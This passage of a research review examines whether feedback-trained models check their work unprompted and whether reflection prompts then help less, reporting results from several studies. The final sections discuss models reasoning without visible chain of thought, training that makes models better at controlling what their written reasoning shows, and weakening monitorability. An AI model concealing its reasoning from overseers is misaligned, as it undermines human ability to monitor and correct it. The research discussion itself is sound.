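First attempts improved as well, although they earned no reward. On the Countdown number puzzle, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's first-attempt accuracy rose from 6.0% to 34.9%, and the gain from a second attempt grew from 4.2 to 10.1 points. Practice at reflection can therefore improve a model's first answers without making later reflection less useful. But the model was told that its first answer was wrong, so this was not intrinsic self-correction.

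### Better answers without written reasoning

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two meanings of internalisation more directly in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, a study of models that take a series of actions in an environment. They trained these models to reason in writing before each action. At several points in training, they compared the action a model chose after reasoning with the one it chose when it had to act immediately.

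Both kinds of action improved together. Reasoning still helped, by about as much as before. The models could therefore use much of what they had learned without first writing any reasoning, as in the second kind of internalisation.

The researchers also replaced a model's reasoning with text that supported a different action. As training went on, models more often kept the action they would have chosen without reasoning. A trained model may still write out reasoning that has less influence on its actions.

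This result may not apply to ordinary reasoning questions. An agent's prompt contains a long history of actions and observations, which often narrows the next step. On the mathematics problems in MATH and on two sets of medical and science questions, where prompts are short, immediate answers did not become more likely to match the answers given after reasoning. The study also measured reasoning in general, only some of which involves checking.

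### Preferring a corrected step

Preference training can target reflection directly if it compares correcting a mistake with carrying on. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) introduces one such method, SFS-DPO.

Its first stage is Step-DPO, an existing method that teaches a model to prefer a correct next step to an incorrect one. The second stage leaves the incorrect step in place and teaches the model to prefer correcting it to continuing from it. On the ticket problem, the text might already contain "4 × 9 = 36". The preferred continuation would be "Wait, this doesn't seem right. The fee applies once, so 4 × 7 + 2 = 30", and the rejected one would be "The total is $36." This stage used 8,416 such comparisons.

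Across seven models, SFS-DPO raised accuracy by an average of 1.11 points on MATH and 0.69 on GSM8K. Step-DPO alone raised it by about 0.90 and 0.31. Training on corrections therefore added only about 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K. A version in which GPT-4o explained each error did slightly better, with total gains of 1.36 and 0.87 points.

The paper also reports a "self-correction rate", which rose in five of the seven models and fell in the other two. It defines this rate as the share of solutions with a self-correction that end in the right answer, but elsewhere treats it as a measure of how often models correct themselves. The rate is therefore weak evidence that the method created a habit of self-correction.

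Flagging more errors did not guarantee higher accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two earlier methods led the model to flag 50% and 55% of its incorrect steps, compared with 33% for SFS-DPO. But SFS-DPO had the highest accuracy of the three on both benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues also tried DPO, training models to prefer solutions that contained a correction over the original correct solutions. Llama's accuracy on Korean GSM8K problems rose from 57.5% to 73.4%. On a separate test of self-correction, its score barely changed, from 34.7% to 35.2%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose by 4.5 points. For Llama, the training mostly improved ordinary problem-solving, perhaps because it also helped the model with Korean.

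### Where human feedback enters

The reward comes directly from people's judgements of answers only in ordinary RLHF and in the helpfulness part of Constitutional AI. For harmlessness, people write the principles and a model applies them. Human feedback also shapes Constitutional AI's revised answers indirectly, because an RLHF-trained assistant writes them.

The other methods depend on correctness. A program scores the answers in SCoRe, RLVR and *Reflect, Retry, Reward*. Reasoning traces come from other models, and Kang and colleagues kept only those that reached the right answer. SFS-DPO is preference training, but correctness, not human preference, determines which step is preferred.

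Human feedback may still have prepared the models for these methods. Most of the experiments began with assistants such as Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to revise when asked. But reflection does not require human feedback. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had no preference training and still reconsiders its answers, as its base model sometimes did.

None of these experiments shows that human ratings of finished answers teach a model to check its reasoning. If a feedback-trained assistant checks its work unprompted, it may well have learned to do so from reasoning traces or RLVR instead.

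## Whether models that already reflect gain less from being told to

The hypothesis that self-reflection prompts help base models more rests on an argument about internalisation, which has three steps:

1. Training on human feedback rewards answers that the model has checked.
2. The trained model therefore checks its answers unprompted.
3. A prompt to check then adds little.

The argument also assumes that base models rarely check their work unprompted but can do so when asked. Otherwise a prompt would help them little too, and D, the difference between the two gains, would be close to zero.

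A small gain from a prompt is not enough to show that a model already checks its work. Let c₀ be the share of answers that a model checks unprompted, c₁ the share it checks when told to, and g the average change in accuracy from checking an answer. If a check is worth the same with or without a prompt, then

gain = (c₁ − c₀) × g.

Suppose that checking an answer raises accuracy by 10 points on average. A prompt that raises the share of checked answers from 20% to 90% then adds 7 points to overall accuracy, but it adds only half a point if the model already checks 85%. A model that checked only 20% of its answers would also gain about half a point if checking raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. The internalisation argument requires a high initial rate of checking (c₀), but a small benefit from checking (g) also makes the gain small.

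A researcher can separate the two explanations by testing the model under three conditions: prevented from checking its work, left alone, and told to check. If the prompt is redundant because the model already checks its work effectively, accuracy should fall when the researcher prevents checking and hardly change when the model is told to check.

### The parallel with "think step by step"

There is good evidence of this pattern for a different prompt, "Let's think step by step". The phrase leads a model to write out its working, often called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. Although this doesn't require the model to check its work, it is like reflection in that a model might learn to do it unprompted.

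Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, gave an early version of ChatGPT each question alone, with the phrase, and with a cue to answer at once, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". They compared the results with published figures for GPT-3, an older model, but those figures covered only the phrase and the answer cue. The table gives accuracy.

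| Task | GPT-3, answer at once | GPT-3, step by step | ChatGPT, answer at once | ChatGPT, question alone | ChatGPT, step by step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 10.4% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 75.8% | 74.4% |
| MultiArith (simpler arithmetic) | 17.7% | 78.7% | 79.0% | 91.8% | 96.0% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 0.2% | 57.6% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 70.4% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 58.9% |
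| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% | 74.0% | 73.2% | 68.3% |

On GSM8K, the phrase was redundant for ChatGPT and made almost no difference, because the model already wrote out its working. The working was useful, since accuracy fell by almost 32 points when the cue made the model answer immediately.

The same assistant did not write out steps unprompted on the last-letter task. Its accuracy was close to zero both when it had to answer immediately and when it was given only the question, and adding the phrase raised it to 70.4%. On CommonSenseQA, the phrase lowered accuracy by about 5 points, so written steps did not help there.

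Chen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was trained on arithmetic questions paired with an instruction to reason in steps, and now follows that instruction whenever it recognises a question as arithmetic. This would explain why it wrote out steps for arithmetic but not for last-letter puzzles. If RLHF had created a general habit of careful working, ChatGPT should have written out steps for the puzzles too. But human raters may have seen few puzzles of that kind, so feedback could still have played a role.

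ChatGPT might instead have memorised answers to the arithmetic questions. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which found that step-by-step prompting helps mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks, points out that a model could reproduce memorised answers without any working. That would also make the phrase seem redundant. But ChatGPT should still be able to give a memorised answer when cued to answer at once, and under that cue it got many GSM8K questions wrong that it answered correctly without it.

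On GSM8K, the phrase added 30.3 points to GPT-3's score and 30.4 to ChatGPT's when both were compared with the answer-at-once cue. Compared with the question alone, it lowered ChatGPT's score by 1.4 points. Setting that loss against GPT-3's gain seems to support the hypothesis more directly, but the two figures use different baselines. ChatGPT could benefit from written working as much as GPT-3 could, and differed mainly in producing it without being asked.

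The GPT-3 model in this comparison was not a base model either. Its figures come from Kojima and colleagues (2022), who used text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The results therefore compare two post-trained models, one of which had learned to show its working on arithmetic.

### Feedback-trained models that still benefit

Newer assistants also differ in how much they gain from the phrase "Let's think step by step". Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models on GSM8K. They either gave the model only the problem or also started its reply with the phrase. The last column divides the gain by the initial error rate.

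| Model | Problem alone | With the phrase | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 points | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 points | 20% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 points | 14% |

All three models are post-trained, but Llama is a general-purpose assistant, Qwen has had more training on reasoning, and Mathstral was tuned for multistep mathematics. Llama gained the most even though it has had preference training through DPO, so preference training alone doesn't make the phrase redundant. The differences in gain correspond more closely to training on worked mathematics than to training on human feedback.

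One problem shows how the models' habits differed. A litre is spilled from 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, and the rest is mixed with 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. Mathstral worked through the steps and reached the right answer, 15 litres of water. Llama began with "16 liters", calculated the correct 15 in its explanation, then subtracted the spilled litre a second time. Because Llama's working came after its answer, it served as a kind of unprompted check, but it did not lead to the right answer.

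Ceiling effects account for part of the difference between the models, as they did for Gemini Pro's small gains from revision. Llama gained six times as many points as the others, but only two to three times as much when gains are measured as a share of each model's errors. But ceiling effects can't explain all of the difference, because Mathstral started about 5 points below Qwen and gained no more.

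Llama's errors may also have been easier to fix. Many of them probably came from committing to an answer before doing the calculation, which the phrase prevents. A model that already writes out its steps makes fewer such errors, and its remaining errors must have other causes. As with Gemini Pro, those errors could be harder to fix because the model has a useful habit or because of something else, such as better knowledge of arithmetic. Only blocking the habit, as the answer-at-once cue did with ChatGPT, distinguishes the two explanations.

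Redundant guidance can also do harm. Pushkin and colleagues gave Llama and Mathstral up to 16 worked examples from the GSM8K training set. This raised Llama's accuracy to about 80% but lowered Mathstral's from 83.8% to at most 74.2%. They suggest that the examples made Mathstral imitate an unfamiliar style, which interfered with solving the problem. A reflection prompt could similarly lower the accuracy of a model that already checks its work in its own way.

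Pushkin and colleagues expect that models will eventually do better without such phrases. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Prompting Science Report 2* that step-by-step prompting is becoming less valuable.

### Asking for a second check

Asking a model to write out its steps adds nothing if it has already done so, but a model that has already checked an answer can check it again. This weakens the parallel between showing one's working and checking.

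Suppose that a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers and that an unprompted check catches half of them, leaving 10. If a prompt then leads to a second check that catches half of the remaining errors, the prompt has raised accuracy by 5 percentage points. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, the prompt has added nothing. The internalisation argument therefore depends both on models having a habit of checking and on repeated checks missing the same errors.

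Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) provide some evidence in *Illusions of reflection* that repeated attempts go wrong in similar ways. They asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and only one right answer, and it could not copy an existing test question.

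The models had to invent questions in half of the sessions and find suitable trick questions from elsewhere in the other half. Three language models judged the questions, and any one of them could reject a question. The model being tested then explained why each rejected question had failed, wrote advice for itself, and tried again both with that advice in its prompt and, for comparison, without it.

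The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but 85% of the failed retries had the same type of fault as the original question. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini produced a well-known riddle about lily pads, with the incorrect reasoning that it was not part of the test. Its second attempt used the riddle again and included a defense of the choice.

The 85% figure covers only retries that failed, and chance alone would have produced about 75% because a few faults, such as copying, were so common. The difference of roughly 10 points suggests only that a model tends to miss the same thing twice. Retrying without advice worked about as well as retrying with two of the three kinds of advice, so much of the improvement probably came from having another attempt.

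The same study tested five reasoning models, which already reflect, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three others, GPT-4.1 and two Llama models. In the statistical test, the reasoning models gained 3.6 points from reflection and the others gained 11.1. This seems to support the third step of the argument, but it conflicts with the study's results for individual models, which average to a gain of about 21.6 points in both groups. The figures of 3.6 and 11.1 also imply an average gain of only 6.4 points across all eight models, while the study reports 21.1.

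The results for individual models therefore show no difference. Reasoning models replaced about 29% of their rejected questions with valid ones, and the other models replaced about 27%. The reasoning models had room to improve, since only 26% of their questions were valid at the start.

The kind of task mattered much more. Models recovered about 44% of their failures when they had to find trick questions but only 13% when they had to invent them. The same models did both tasks, so a general habit of checking cannot explain the difference. Something about inventing questions made a second attempt less useful, which means a lower g in the formula.

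These retries used the judges' verdicts on which questions had failed, so they are not intrinsic self-correction. The model also kept every valid question, so reflection could not lower its score.

### Blocking and adding reflection in reasoning models

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, came closer to the three-condition test. They tested eight small reasoning models (up to 14 billion parameters) from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

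They then found about 13,400 places where a model had spontaneously written one of nine words associated with doubt or checking, such as "wait", "hmm" or "check". From each place, they generated eight continuations that kept the word and eight in which the model could not use any of the nine. The difference in accuracy between the two sets is an estimate of how much the reflection helped.

Small models used these words often but gained little from them, and the benefit grew considerably with model size. A small reasoning model can therefore reflect often (a high c₀) without making much progress (a low g). This fits Kang and colleagues' earlier finding that most reflections in reasoning models repeat the previous answer. A prompt would add little to such a model because its reflection achieves little, not because it has already gained most of what reflection can offer.

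The ban was imprecise because its list included "might" and "seems", which have many uses besides checking, and because a model could still check its work in other words. The increase with size is harder to explain this way, unless larger models rely more on those words for other purposes.

Reflection helped mainly where the model was uncertain but could still sometimes reach the right answer. Lee and colleagues call these cases execution bottlenecks. In a knowledge bottleneck, the model seems to lack something it needs, such as a theorem or a fact about a chemical reaction. They classified a point in the model's reasoning as a knowledge bottleneck if none of eight continuations from it reached the right answer.

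To see what would help there, they interrupted incorrect reasoning 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through and added one of three texts. The first was a cue such as "Wait, let me double-check." The second was a hint for that problem, written by a much stronger model, that didn't give away the answer. The third was a hint for an unrelated problem. These points had produced no right answers before, so accuracy could only rise or stay at zero. The unrelated hint shows how much of a rise to expect from chance or from the interruption itself.

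The unrelated hint helped little, the cue to reflect helped modestly, and the relevant hint helped much more. So the cue added something even in models that already reflect, but most of what these models lacked was information, which checking their work could not have supplied. Missing knowledge was also a more common obstacle in science than in mathematics, so a reflection prompt may add less in science, whether or not the model already reflects.

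Which group a point falls into depends partly on the number of attempts. Lee and colleagues took 76 points with no success in eight attempts and increased the attempts to 64, which produced at least one right answer at 28 of them. Cues to reflect still did little at those 28 points, while relevant hints helped substantially.

Lee and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B to ask a stronger model questions when it got stuck. At the points where it chose to ask, the reply raised its chance of solving the problem by 5.3 percentage points on average, while making it continue reasoning alone brought essentially no improvement. Training had taught this model to ask when its own reasoning was unlikely to help, so the result does not apply to every point in a solution.

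Lee and colleagues added their cues only to incorrect reasoning, so the modest benefit they found is at best an upper limit on what the cues would add across all answers.

### What raters would have to reward

The evidence so far concerns whether a prompt to reflect is redundant for models that already do so. Whether human feedback rewards checking, the first step of the argument, is a separate question. A check can earn a higher rating only if it changes something that raters notice.

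Suppose that checking its answers raises a model's share of right answers from 80% to 84%, and that raters overlook half of all errors. The share of answers that look right to them rises only from 90% to 92%, so training on their ratings rewards 2 points of improvement, while RLVR would reward all 4. Even a slight dislike of visible second thoughts among raters could cancel those 2 points.

The second step, that feedback-trained models check their answers unprompted, has little support, at least for visible checking. The assistants Tsui tested usually didn't correct errors planted in their own replies, and Olmo 3 already wrote "wait" before it had any preference training.

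Under this kind of feedback, a model would do best to check its answer without showing the check, because it would be right more often and avoid any penalty for hesitating. The internalisation argument could therefore still hold for feedback-trained models if they check their answers this way.

### Checking that leaves no written trace

A model does a lot of computation before it writes each token, and some of it could involve comparing or rejecting possible answers. Researchers estimate how much models can work out this way by making them answer without written reasoning.

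Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and measured difficulty by how long people take. Without chain of thought, models such as GPT-5.5 were right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this length had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, a rough estimate because the model solved nearly everything in the test.

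The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved problems without any written working, including ones that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such changes as part of a wider weakening of the properties that let people oversee AI systems.

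By this measure, a current model can easily solve a school arithmetic problem without writing out its reasoning. On the ticket problem, it could in principle consider and reject $36 before writing "$30". If it did, a prompt to check its answer would add nothing.

But a model can solve a problem without written working and without checking its answer. The model may have calculated $30 correctly the first time. The time estimates describe how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its steps, so they show that hidden checking is possible, but not that it happens.

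They also give little reason to credit human feedback. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves as the base model's perplexity falls, that is, as it gets better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's architecture also helped. Both are in place before preference training begins. If hidden checking is part of this ability, a strong base model may already do some of it, and the difference in c₀ between it and its feedback-trained descendant could be small.

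Later training may affect what a model's written reasoning shows. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling the content of that reasoning. Two models could then do the same amount of checking but write down different amounts of it. Banning words such as "wait" would not reveal whether they check equally, since a ban blocks only written reflection.
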